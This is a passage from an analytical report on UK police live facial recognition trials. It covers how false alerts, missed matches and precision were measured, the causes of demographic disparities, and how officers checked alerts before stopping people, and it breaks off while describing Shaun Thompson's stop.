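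Finding the person after a good alert was also difficult. The cameras were zoomed in so tightly that operators could see a face but few of the surroundings, and a description of the person was of little use in a rugby crowd wearing the same red jerseys. Commanders often called the street officers away to other work. At the boxing match, an operator wanted a woman's identity checked but had nobody to send.

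The trial's records had serious gaps. Operators first used ordinary notebooks as logbooks, and some wrote down every detail while others left out the decision. A third of the alerts at the autumn rugby matches had no clear outcome. Purpose-made logbooks reduced this to 4 of 48 alerts at the Six Nations. The evaluators counted 91 alerts at the autumn matches, but the force counted 79 because it excluded alerts for a police officer it had put on the live watchlist to test the app.

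Poor records also ruined the main attempt to count misses. At the final, the force had put police staff on a "blue" watchlist to test whether the software would spot them. The software raised 367 alerts against their photographs. Operators marked 196 as wrong and recorded no decision on 157, which leaves at most 14 marked correct. Recording then deteriorated so much that the evaluators left the blue alerts out of later results. To count misses, the force would have needed both better alert records and a record of when each staff member passed a camera.

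For the first five months, the force did not know how many faces the software had scanned, so it could not work out a false positive identification rate. Two thousand false alerts would be one in 50 if the software had scanned 100,000 faces, and one in 500 if it had scanned a million. NEC built a face counter called Flow, which the force ran in one van at two of the November 2017 rugby matches.

### Seven volunteers at a rugby match

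To make up for the failed blue watchlist, the evaluators ran their own seeded test at the Italy match on 11 March 2018. They added photographs of seven volunteers to the watchlist. Together the volunteers made more than 90 passes, noting the time of each. They strolled, walked fast and jogged, looked at their phones, and put on hats, scarves, glasses, headscarves and false moustaches. The evaluators then searched the software's records for each pass.

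The software recognised the volunteers on 76 per cent of passes. The report also gives a figure of 81 per cent, which leaves out the passes in which volunteers walked straight towards the camera. The evaluators had expected that to be the easiest condition, but the software missed people unusually often and nobody could explain why. Leaving out an unexplained bad result is hard to justify, so 76 per cent is the better figure. With about 90 passes, chance alone could move it by nearly nine points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because the passes came from only seven people.

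The test was more useful for finding out why the software missed people. One volunteer had blinked and tried not to laugh in his photograph, and the software missed him half the time. A cap pulled low and large glasses reduced the scores. When all seven volunteers walked past in a group, the software recognised every one, although it was set to analyse five faces per frame. The evaluators had no money to test darkness, bad weather or differences between ethnic groups. They saw no overt racial discrimination during the trial, but they did not measure error rates by ethnicity and could easily have missed it.

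### How much the new algorithm helped

After the evaluators' interim report on the final, NEC offered a newer algorithm, and by November 2017 the force had it on all the laptops it used for live facial recognition. Operators had confirmed 3 per cent of 2,710 alerts with the old algorithm, and they confirmed 26 per cent of 146 with the new one. The evaluators called the improvement remarkable, but much besides the algorithm had also changed.

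| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Watchlist photographs | Alerts | Confirmed by operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, May–June 2017 | Old | 0.55 | Mixed quality | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival, September 2017 | Old | 0.60 | Good custody images | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Boxing match, October 2017 | Old, with new on one laptop | 0.57 | Mostly good custody images | 60 | 5 (8%) |
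| Autumn rugby, November–December 2017 | New | 0.57 | Good custody images | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Six Nations rugby, February–March 2018 | New | 0.59 | Good custody images | 48 | 22 (46%) |

The old algorithm had the highest precision in the table when used with a stricter threshold and better photographs, though 18 alerts are too few to prove much. Precision also tripled between the autumn and the Six Nations with the same algorithm. Between those two series, the force raised the threshold, introduced new logbooks and replaced the faulty cameras, and its operators gained experience. The logs cannot show how much each change contributed.

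The best evidence for the new algorithm comes from the boxing match, where it ran on one laptop alongside the old algorithm, using the same camera feeds. It raised alerts that the old algorithm missed, and at dusk it found most of the faces in view when the old one found none. The comparison shows that the new algorithm was better, but we can't tell by how much because the force moved the laptop around during the day and nobody kept a systematic tally.

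The force could hardly have left known faults in place for the sake of a cleaner experiment, because members of the public would have faced more false alerts. But it could have recorded volunteers at one deployment and run the video through both algorithms, at several thresholds and with both sets of photographs. The National Physical Laboratory used a similar method in 2022.

The force's retrospective searches had the same problem. The share of usable images that produced a possible match rose from 51 to 73 per cent with the new algorithm, but over the same period the staff who ran the searches were also teaching colleagues to send better pictures. Even then the software rejected about two-thirds of the images, and many of the bad ones were phone photographs of a CCTV screen.

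### Which faults could have come to light earlier

Laboratory tests could have exposed the main causes of the excessive false alerts and missed people. They would have needed the force's own laptops, cameras and photographs, because NIST had tested none of them. A rehearsal with volunteers on a real street would have exposed most of the problems between the van and the officers outside. The remaining faults came from months of use, staff turnover and competing police work, which are hard to reproduce in a test. Deciding which faults each kind of test would have caught is a judgement, and the camera fault is the most debatable because the manufacturer might have caught it at the factory.

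| Earliest stage | Fault | What would have revealed it | Position by March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Threshold too low | Replaying crowd video against the watchlist at several thresholds | Raised to 0.59 |
| Laboratory test | Poor photographs and lambs | Comparing each watchlist photograph with thousands of other people's | Poor images removed, some lambs left |
| Laboratory test | Freezing and delays in crowds | Playing crowded video through the actual laptops | Limit cut to a sixth, still froze |
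| Laboratory test | Failure in low light | Dimming the lights in front of the actual cameras | Better at dusk, failed after dark |
| Laboratory test | No count of faces scanned | Trying to calculate a false positive rate | Counter tried in one van |
| Realistic rehearsal | App lost its connection | Officers carrying phones around a street on the police network | Abandoned |
| Realistic rehearsal | Cameras zoomed out too far | Operators setting up the cameras themselves | Mainly an early problem |
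| Realistic rehearsal | Officers could not find the person flagged | Volunteers in similar clothes walking in a crowd | Partly improved |
| Realistic rehearsal | Logs left out decisions | Checking a day's logs against the software's records | New logbooks, some gaps left |
| Live use | Street officers called away | Other incidents on a busy day | Improved |
| Live use | New operators without formal training | Staff changes over several months | Not fixed |
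| Live use | All 14 extra cameras steamed up | Months of use | Replaced under warranty |
| Live use | One van apparently left on old settings | Repeated changes across several vans | Evaluators noticed it in the exported data |

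## Measuring error rates in the street

South Wales Police could estimate the precision of its alerts from records of which ones were correct, but it could not estimate its false positive identification rate (FPIR) because it had no count of passers-by.

| Rate | Formula | What the force must record |
|---|---|---|
| TPIR | Correct alerts ÷ all passes by people on the watchlist | Every pass by known people on the list, including passes that raised no alert |
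| FPIR | False alerts ÷ all passes by people not on the watchlist | The false alerts, and the number of people who passed |
| Precision | Correct alerts ÷ all alerts | Every alert, and whether it was correct |

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) uses two measures of accuracy, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR). The College expects forces to report both to the senior officer responsible for the system. The document leaves out precision, the share of alerts that are correct, although any force with a decent alert log can calculate it.

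The FPIR also depends on how people are counted. The National Physical Laboratory merged the sightings from its two cameras into single passes before it calculated any rates, whereas police forces usually publish "faces seen", which can include the same person several times. Counting everyone twice halves the FPIR but doesn't reduce the number of false alerts.

### One trial, two error rates

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the software has a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89 per cent and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.017 per cent. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) gave these rates for Corsight's software with a list of 18,000.

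- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.89 = 17.8
- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.00017 = 17.0
- Precision: 17.8 ÷ 34.8 = 51 per cent

The system wrongly flagged 17 people, which was half of all alerts and one in nearly 6,000 passers-by. A campaigner can truthfully cite the first rate and the police the second.

Precision also depends heavily on how many wanted people happen to be in the crowd. The software in this table never changes:

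| People on the watchlist among 100,000 passers-by | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 17 | 9% |
| 20 | 17.8 | 17 | 51% |
| 200 | 178 | 17 | 91% |

A force can therefore raise its precision by parking the van where wanted people go. That is good police work, but the gain does not come from the algorithm. A low FPIR also does not guarantee high precision. At 0.1 per cent, the maximum the College of Policing suggests, the crowd in the example would produce 100 false alerts and 18 correct ones. The system would meet the guideline, but more than four in five of its alerts would be wrong.

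According to the same guidance for forces, crowd size affects the number of false alerts more than watchlist length does. But under the NPL's scaling rule the two matter equally, because doubling either one doubles the false alerts.

The best-known dispute over which denominator to use followed the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project's *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2*, a University of Essex evaluation of the Metropolitan Police trials. Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that only eight of 42 matches were correct in the six trials the researchers attended. Headlines described the other 34 matches as "81 per cent inaccurate". Mansfield put the error rate in the police trials of 2016 to 2019 at about one false alert per 1,000 passes. At that rate, 34 false alerts would come from about 34,000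 passes, so the two figures can describe the same events.

Thompson went further and wrote that the system misidentified people "who were then wrongly stopped". The 81 per cent figure does not show that, because it counts alerts, and an operator may dismiss an alert before anyone approaches the person.

Both sides had picked a meaningful number. Someone deciding whether to walk down the street wants the FPIR, which is the chance that the system will wrongly flag them. An officer deciding whether to stop someone after an alert needs the precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. An officer who takes an FPIR of "one in 1,000" as the chance that an alert is wrong has made a serious mistake.

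The Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25 look good by either measure. Of its 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were correct, a precision of 99.5 per cent, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. POST gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent, which implies that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces. Neither measure counts the wanted people who walked past without raising an alert.

### Counting the misses

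Ordinary deployments do not show how many people on the watchlist passed the cameras, so they cannot be used to calculate the share the system missed. On 28 June 2018 the Metropolitan Police ran cameras for six hours at Stratford in east London with 486 people on the watchlist. *Face Recognition* (2024), which proposes a framework for judging whether a deployment is proportionate, reports 13 matches and three arrests. It is not known how many of the 486 came through Stratford that day; it could have been 14 or 60.

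A seeded test can measure how often the system recognises people on a watchlist, provided that somebody logs every pass by the people on the "blue" watchlist. The Metropolitan Police ran seeded tests in its trials, and Mansfield's recognition rate of about 72 per cent for the police trials of that period depends on tests of this kind. South Wales Police tried one at the Champions League final but got no usable result because it had no reliable log.

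The number of passes limits what a seeded test can show. If the software recognises volunteers on 44 of 50 passes, the measured TPIR is 88 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 76 to 94 per cent. At 440 of 500 passes, the interval narrows to 85 to 91 per cent. A force can use fifty passes to check whether the system is working at all, but not whether a software update has raised the TPIR from 80 to 88 per cent.

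Even those intervals are too narrow if the same few volunteers make many passes, as they did in Cardiff. In the NPL's Corsight test, the standard error of the TPIR would have been about 0.5 percentage points if all 3,988 passes had been independent. The laboratory, which averaged over people, reported 0.9, so the passes gave only as much precision as about 1,200 independent ones. By the same proportion, 500 passes by 50 volunteers would be equivalent to about 150 independent passes, with a margin of error of roughly five points either way. A force that can run only a fixed number of passes should recruit more volunteers and have each make fewer.

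Seeded volunteers are also easier to recognise than the people the police want, because their photographs are recent and they have no reason to avoid the camera. The NPL acknowledges that some people in a real crowd hide their faces, deliberately or not, and that its test concentrated on faces the system could process. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) measured with volunteers is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

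### Why one system scored 89 and 51 per cent

Essex Police commissioned two seeded tests of the Corsight software it uses. The NPL's replay of the 2022 footage gave a true positive identification rate of 89 per cent at a threshold of 55. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reported that the University of Cambridge's test gave 50.7 per cent at the same threshold. If 20 wanted people walked by, a force would expect to find about 18 of them at the first rate and about ten at the second.

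In February 2025 the Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey tested the force's own equipment on the street in Chelmsford. They had 188 actors of varied age, sex and ethnicity walk past marked police vans. In *Equality impact assessment* (2026), Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the Essex deployments, describes the study as a broad replication of the NPL's earlier test of NEC's software.

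The NPL's own results rule out several explanations for the gap.

- Threshold. Both teams report results at 55. In the NPL's test, moving the threshold all the way from 45 to 63 lowered the TPIR only from 94 to 83 per cent.
- Watchlist length. The NPL searched a list of 180,000 images, far longer than any the force uses. A longer list does not make the right person easier to find.
- The volunteers. Among the NPL's groups by sex and ethnicity, the TPIR ranged from 86 to 94 per cent, so no mix of those groups could bring the average down to 51.

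The remaining possible explanations are the images and the software version. The true positive identification rate ranged from 84 to 93 per cent across the NPL's five summer test days. The Cambridge video came from different cameras, in a different town, in winter. The Cambridge researchers also set out to study partly covered faces, whereas the NPL had asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones. Corsight altered its algorithm after seeing the Cambridge results, so the two teams may have tested different versions.

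The pictures are the likelier cause, given how badly darkness and camera settings affected the South Wales trial, but nobody has established this. In November 2025 Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. Essex Police's *Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (2026) states that both studies showed the algorithm "performs at a high level", but it omits the 50.7 per cent figure and does not explain the difference. If the Cambridge team kept its video, the NPL could settle much of the question by running that video through its own copy of the software. A result near 51 per cent would point to the cameras and street conditions, while a result near 89 per cent would point to the software version or its settings.

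One field result seems to favour the lower figure. On 19 October 2024 the force scanned 39,401 faces in Southend against a list of 1,322 people and got five alerts, one of them false. Jennings reports that staff later replayed the footage at a threshold of 40 and got four more alerts. The four people resembled their watchlist photographs, but not conclusively. If all four were genuine matches, the live system had found four wanted people and missed at least four, which is close to the Cambridge result. But at the NPL's rates, a crowd and list of that size would produce eight or nine false alerts at a threshold of 40, so some of the four may have been lookalikes.

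Whether the system identifies 51 or 89 per cent of wanted people affects where the force should set its threshold. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told Essex that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would add 1.7 percentage points to identifications and 0.23 points to false alarms, and that this was not necessarily worth doing. Both figures come from the NPL's test, which used a list of 180,000 images. With a list of 2,000, the added false alarms would be about 0.0026 per cent of passes. In a crowd of 100,000 with 20 wanted people, that would still mean seven or eight extra false alerts for each extra person found, which supports Taylor's advice. But if the system is missing half of the wanted people, a lower threshold might find many more of them than the NPL's figures suggest. The Cambridge report recommended lowering the threshold.

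### What zero false alerts prove

Essex Police resumed facial recognition deployments in April 2026. By late July it had deployed 22 times, scanned 353,000 faces and received 173 alerts, none of them a false match, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

A sample with no errors sets an upper limit on the true error rate, which may still be above zero. If p is the true FPIR and n is the number of passes, the chance of seeing no false alert is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). That chance falls to 5 per cent when np reaches 3. So after n passes without a false alert, a force can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. For 353,000 passes, the limit is about one in 118,000.

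Zero false alerts in 353,000 passes comfortably meets the College of Policing's guideline of one in 1,000, which a force could demonstrate with about 3,000 passes without a false alert. It is also better than the NPL's tests predict. At a threshold of 55, the NPL's rates predict about six false alerts in 353,000 passes with a list of 1,800 images, and about 62 with a list of 18,000. The lists that Essex Police has published for 16 deployments in 2026 ranged from 1,872 to 2,645 images and averaged about 2,230, so the rates predict seven or eight false alerts. If that prediction were exact, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand.

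The same thing has happened on a larger scale elsewhere. The predictions below are the NPL's rates for each product multiplied by the number of faces scanned.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Typical watchlist | False alerts predicted | False alerts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, August 2024 to August 2025 | 2,586,230 | about 2,000 | about 50 | 4 |
| Essex, April to July 2026 | 353,000 | about 2,230 | 7 or 8 | 0 |
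| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | about 3.3 million | about 10,000 | about 550 | 10 |

The threshold does not explain the Essex gap. Jennings states that the force has used 55 for every deployment. (An earlier impact assessment had promised 0.6 or above, a figure that Big Brother Watch traced to the NPL's test of NEC's product, which Essex does not use.)

The makeup of the crowd partly explains the gap between predicted and recorded false alerts. One Black woman caused five of the seven false alerts in the NPL's test, and the 168 White volunteers caused none. Crowds in Essex are much more heavily White than the test group. If no one like her walks past, the prediction for April to July falls to about two false alerts, and recording none would not be surprising.

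Poor pictures may explain more. When a face is small, turned away or in shadow, its similarity score drops against everyone, including the right person and any lookalikes, so the system misses more wanted people but also raises fewer false alerts. In the NPL's test, there were no false alerts above a score of 61, while the TPIR was still over 80 per cent. We should expect a system that finds only half of its targets to flag hardly any strangers. If the Cambridge figure is right, the lack of false alerts since April may be partly due to the same low scores that cause the misses.

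After three false alerts in nine days in August 2025, Essex Police raised the minimum face size that the software will compare from 50 to 60 pixels and began rejecting watchlist photographs in which the face is under 100 pixels wide. Both changes should reduce false alerts, but the first may also increase misses. A force that tightens its settings should run a new seeded test afterwards, because its log will show any drop in false alerts but not any increase in misses.

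How the force counts false alerts matters most, and its records are confusing. Its web page gives a sound definition, which counts an alert as false if the operator, or an officer who speaks to the person, decides that they are not the person on the list. But the same page calls any match the software makes a "positive alert". In each of the 16 deployments it lists, the number of positive alerts equals the total number of alerts. These add up to 145 alerts, while officers made 118 "positive interventions". For the other 27 alerts, "positive" does not show that anybody confirmed an identity.

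One of those records lists 15 alerts, no incorrect alerts and one incorrect intervention. Officers may have received a correct alert and then stopped the wrong person in the crowd, or somebody may have recorded a false alert in the wrong column. In that case, the force has had at least one false alert since April.

For the whole period to late July, 143 of the 173 alerts led to an intervention and 30 did not. A correct alert may not lead to an intervention if officers lose the person in a crowd or have already dealt with them. In the worst case, with all 30 false, the false alert rate would be about one in 12,000, which is worse than the NPL predicts. A force can fill this gap in the data by sorting its alerts into confirmed correct, confirmed false and unresolved, and publishing all three numbers. Essex Police already has the categories it needs, because its policy distinguishes a true alert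 from a "confirmed true alert".

The number of faces scanned is also uncertain. Jennings and the force's web page both give four false alerts over 76 deployments, but Jennings gives 2,586,230 faces, or one false alert in about 650,000, while the web page gives "more than 108,000", or one in 27,000. The page also equates a false alert rate of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500. The 0.17 per cent in the NPL's report is for 180,000 images, while the one in 57,000 is for 1,800.

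Jennings's account supports the web page's explanation, poor photographs, for only two of the four false alerts. One involved a thumbnail used by mistake in October 2024, and the other a tiny image that the system should have rejected in August 2025. In another case the photograph was of reasonable quality, but the passer-by looked like the person in it and scored 55.19, just over the threshold. In the last, a large picture of a missing child in profile matched a stranger at 75.46, a score that no sensible threshold would have excluded. The NPL's test could not have revealed an error like this because its list held only custody photographs, and none of its false matches scored above 61.

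### Who gets the false alerts

South Wales Police tried to use its alert log to show that its software treated people alike. For the *Bridges* case, Police Constable Dominic Edgell reviewed the alerts from after the Champions League final until June 2018, and the Court of Appeal set out his figures.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 18% |
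| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 28% |

Edgell also classified the people by appearance. "White north European" people accounted for 98 per cent of the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones. He concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

The figures support neither that conclusion nor its opposite. Women's alerts were wrong more often than men's, but precision also falls when fewer wanted women are in the crowd. A fair comparison needs the FPIR for each sex, which depends on how many men and women walked past. Women received 84 of the 208 false alerts, or 40 per cent. If they made up half the crowd, the software was less likely to flag an innocent woman than an innocent man, but if they made up 30 per cent, as they might at some sports events, it was more likely to. Edgell added that many of the women's false alerts came from two watchlist photographs that readily match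 other people's faces, which may account for much of the difference.

The ethnicity figures have the same gap. Unless more than 98.5 per cent of passers-by were White, the software flagged innocent White people at a higher rate than everyone else, which is the reverse of what the NPL found. A mostly White watchlist could produce that result, because it would contain few faces for a Black passer-by to resemble. Edgell's figures are not enough to test this explanation either.

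The force did not know who had passed the cameras because it deleted the data on unmatched faces almost at once. Its barrister argued that this made the information impossible to get, and the judges accepted the point. They still held, in ruling on the force's equality duty, that the software might have a built-in bias that needed testing. Deleting the data protects passers-by from surveillance, but it also removes the denominator needed to check whether the system is fair to them. Essex Police likewise told its Data Ethics Committee that it deletes unmatched images within 0.4 seconds and cannot determine whom the algorithm has missed.

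One imperfect way around this is to use the ordinary video, which forces typically keep for about a month. Staff could draw a random sample of passers-by from it and count them by apparent sex, age and ethnicity. A sample of 1,000 would estimate each group's share to within about three percentage points. But judging ethnicity from video is unreliable, and the count would mean examining people whom the force has promised to ignore. The NPL's method remains the better way to compare groups because volunteers in a seeded test can describe their own ethnicity.

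Some imbalances are large enough to be informative even without exact figures for who walked past the cameras. The Metropolitan Police's annual report for 2024–25 recorded that eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged were Black. If 30 per cent of passers-by were Black and everyone faced the same risk of being wrongly flagged, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about once in 600 times. If half of passers-by were Black, this would happen about once in 18 times. Few London crowds are half Black, so the difference is probably real, although one person who passed several times could have distorted such a small count. The algorithm need not be the only cause, because a watchlist with many Black people on it gives a Black passer-by more chances to resemble someone listed.

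In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a London Assembly member, makes the broader charge that the police use the technology disproportionately against Black people and people from other ethnic minorities. This charge concerns where the police send the vans and whom they put on the lists, so it could be true even if the software never made a mistake.

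Smaller forces have too few errors to learn much this way. Suppose one person in ten in a crowd belongs to a group with five times the FPIR of everyone else. That group would receive about 36 per cent of the false alerts. Essex had only four false alerts in its first year, and with that number there is a 17 per cent chance that none would involve anyone from the group.

The Cambridge test found racial differences that the Essex log could not have shown. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system misidentified six people, four of them Black, although only one in four actors was Black. Chance alone would produce four or more out of six about once in 27 times. The larger finding was that, at a threshold of 55, the system correctly recognised Black actors on the watchlist more often than White ones, by about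 ten percentage points. The NPL's test found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

This kind of differential means that a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted White person who walks down the same street, though it does not directly harm innocent passers-by. Essex Police checked its past alerts, interventions and arrests and found no disparity between groups. That check has the same weakness as Edgell's, because the force does not know which wanted people walked past unrecognised and does not normally record the ethnic makeup of its watchlists. If its log showed more correct alerts for Black people, the force could not tell whether the software recognised them better or whether more of them had been on the list and in the street. The Cambridge researchers could tell, because they knew who all 188 of their actors were and when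 each had walked past.

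## How officers check alerts

Police forces answer concerns about false alerts by pointing out that an officer decides whom to stop. The Data Protection Act 2018 generally forbids the police to base a decision that significantly affects someone on automated processing alone. Under the government's surveillance camera code, in place since 2013, a person should also intervene before facial recognition affects anybody. But an officer who accepts every alert might satisfy both rules without protecting anyone. To know whether the check works, a force has to measure how many false alerts its officers reject and how many correct ones they reject by mistake.

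### From the alert to the identity check

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) examines this check most closely. This University of Essex evaluation was the source of the "81 per cent inaccurate" headlines. Researchers sat with the operators during the last six of the force's ten trial deployments. An alert went through four steps, and problems occurred at each.

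1. An operator in a control room or van compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decided whether they probably showed the same person. In Leicester Square one officer accepted a match almost instantly and ran after the person himself, because his radio and tablet had failed. A later look showed that the two faces had eyes of different colours.
2. The operator radioed a description to officers on the street. One description amounted to a woman in a black coat with a fur hood, on the coldest day of the winter.
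3. The street officers looked for the person. They lost four people in the crowd, and sometimes they set off before the operator had finished deciding.
4. The officers asked the person to prove their identity, usually with a document and otherwise with a mobile fingerprint scanner. If the person refused the scan, officers could arrest them and take them to a police station. One person proved to be the right match but was no longer wanted, because the watchlist was out of date.

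The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes the Metropolitan Police policy in force since September 2024. The "engagement officers", who approach people, now also assess the images and decide whether a match is viable. The force still has an "LFR operator", but that person watches the video to keep the system working and to support the engagement officers. The arrangement saves time and radio messages, but the policy does not require a second person, away from the street, to agree before a stop.

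### Eight correct matches out of 42

The software raised 46 alerts during the six deployments. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before street officers were in place and one repeat alert for a person already checked.

| Deployment | Alerts analysed | Accepted by officers | People stopped | Confirmed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
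| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 26 | 22 | 8 |

Officers were supposed to accept a match only if it was more likely than not to be right, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. At Stratford they accepted all five alerts, all of which were wrong. No officer rejected an alert until midway through the third deployment.

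The check removed some errors. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or about half. The share may be lower, because nobody checked the identities of the four people lost in the crowd, and some of those alerts may also have been false.

The researchers recorded a similarity score for each of the 37 alerts in Soho and Romford, so the officers' decisions can be compared with the effect of changing the threshold, which the force set at 0.55.

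| Similarity score | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.59 | 28 | 14 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.60 and above | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

With a threshold of 0.60, officers would have wrongly stopped one person instead of nine, and found six of the eight people they were looking for. The force was asking its officers to sort out alerts that a higher threshold would have prevented. These numbers are small, and it is easy to pick a good threshold afterwards, but Mansfield later recommended 0.6 or higher on much better evidence.

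The Metropolitan Police criticised the report when it came out in July 2019. Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball said the force was "extremely disappointed" with its "negative and unbalanced tone", according to the trade journalist Tony Thompson. Ball said that the deployments had found wanted offenders and that the public would expect the police to try new methods. The trials did find wanted people. The force also preferred to count errors as a share of all the faces scanned, which gave a rate of 0.1 per cent, but that figure does not show how well officers judged the alerts. The force had declined the chance to respond to a draft, and the researchers had agreed the statistics with its technical team.

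### A readiness to stop people

Fussey and Murray saw what they called a "presumption to intervene", which came from several habits. When two operators disagreed about a match, they still sent officers after the person. Operators also radioed descriptions before they had decided whether a match was correct, to give the street team a head start. Whenever they did this, officers tried to stop the person, even if the operators then rejected the match.

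At Romford the force gave street officers handheld devices that received alerts at the same moment as the control room, intending this as a second check. But the devices also displayed possible matches below the threshold. Street officers never used the devices to call off a stop that the operators wanted, and often used them to stop people whom the operators had rejected. On the last day street officers made the decisive choice in at least five stops, and three of those five stops were of the wrong person.

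A second check reduces false stops only if the operator and the street officer must both accept the match. Suppose each catches 60 per cent of false alerts, and their mistakes are unrelated. With one check, 40 per cent of false alerts lead to a stop. If both must accept the match, the figure falls to 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If either can act alone, it rises to 64 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). In practice their mistakes are related, since both look at the same two pictures, so a second check would help less.

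Officers wrongly stopped five people on the last day, including a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. His match scored 0.56, and the operators judged it not credible, but the street officers had already acted on the alert on their own devices. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. A researcher nearby described him as visibly distressed. Senior officers accepted afterwards that the force had to change how it approached people, though more than one said it was hard for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to behave on the street.

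The street officers were right to overrule the control room in one case. They correctly stopped two people, and the operators had rejected the match for one of them. A rule requiring officers to follow the operators' decision would have let that wanted person go.

### How software and officers influence each other

Fussey and colleagues, who combined the London observations with those from South Wales, argue that "assisted" describes police facial recognition better than "automated". Officers choose the watchlist and the threshold, which determine whom the software flags. The software's alerts then determine whom officers look at with suspicion, before they have noticed anything themselves.

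South Wales Police told operators to ignore the similarity scores and compare the faces, but operators read high scores aloud, and in London a high score sometimes settled the decision to stop someone. Relying on the score counts the same evidence twice, because the software has already used it to raise the alert. Some operators also considered the offence listed beside the photograph. A serious offence is a good reason to compare the faces more carefully, but it isn't evidence that they match.

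The number of alerts also affects how officers check them. At the Champions League final, South Wales operators dealt with 2,632 alerts and accepted 3 per cent. In London, operators accepted 62 per cent of 42 alerts. The comparison is rough, because the Welsh watchlist contained many poor photographs, but researchers also saw the pace affect individual officers and operators. One Welsh operator lost faith in the system after a run of false alerts. At Stratford, officers waited through a ten-hour deployment for a single alert, rushed to respond to it and stopped the wrong person. Fussey and colleagues suggest that after hours of boredom officers can welcome an alert as a chance to act. If so, a force should test its operators again whenever it changes the threshold or the watchlist, since either change can alter the number of alerts.

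Briefings did not help officers check alerts. They heard that human judgement was critical, but at one briefing they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded".

### Matching the faces of strangers

An operator checking an alert has to judge whether two pictures show the same stranger. This is much harder than recognising a friend, which most people can do even from a bad photograph, and that ability makes them overconfident about strangers.

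Experience does not seem to make people much better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and did no better than students on a similar task. Some officers were very accurate, but length of service did not predict which ones. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues had people search for a face in lists of candidates picked out by software. Untrained participants were wrong more than half the time and passport officers were no better, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. This task is closer to a retrospective search than to a live alert, where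 the operator normally judges one pair of faces. Still, the result suggests that a force gains more from choosing and training specialists than from rotating ordinary officers through the van.

Knowing what the computer decided also changes how people judge faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were, and told some of them that a computer or a person had already judged the pair. The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well, but a label saying "same person" made them readier to call a pair a match. An alert may have the same effect on operators, who see only pairs the software has already flagged.

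*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) tested whether people can correct the mistakes of accurate software. Volunteers were more accurate when they saw the decisions of a system that was right more than 90 per cent of the time than when they worked on their own. They were still less accurate than the system alone, because they missed many of its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions. Operators work under time pressure that the volunteers did not face but, unlike the volunteers, they can ask an officer to speak to the person.

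Some forces hope to solve the problem with "super-recognisers", people who are unusually good at recognising faces. The Metropolitan Police used some in its trials, mostly on the street. The Forensic Science Regulator, who oversees standards for scientific evidence, objected that their work had no validated method and no known error rate. The Court of Appeal said in *Bridges* that people make mistakes in identification. In the United States, officers have made wrongful arrests after reviewing a computer match themselves.

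### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner in his thirties, near London Bridge station after facial recognition software matched him to a photograph of his brother. Thompson was on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep young people out of violence. A court had issued a warrant for his brother, who was accused of breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

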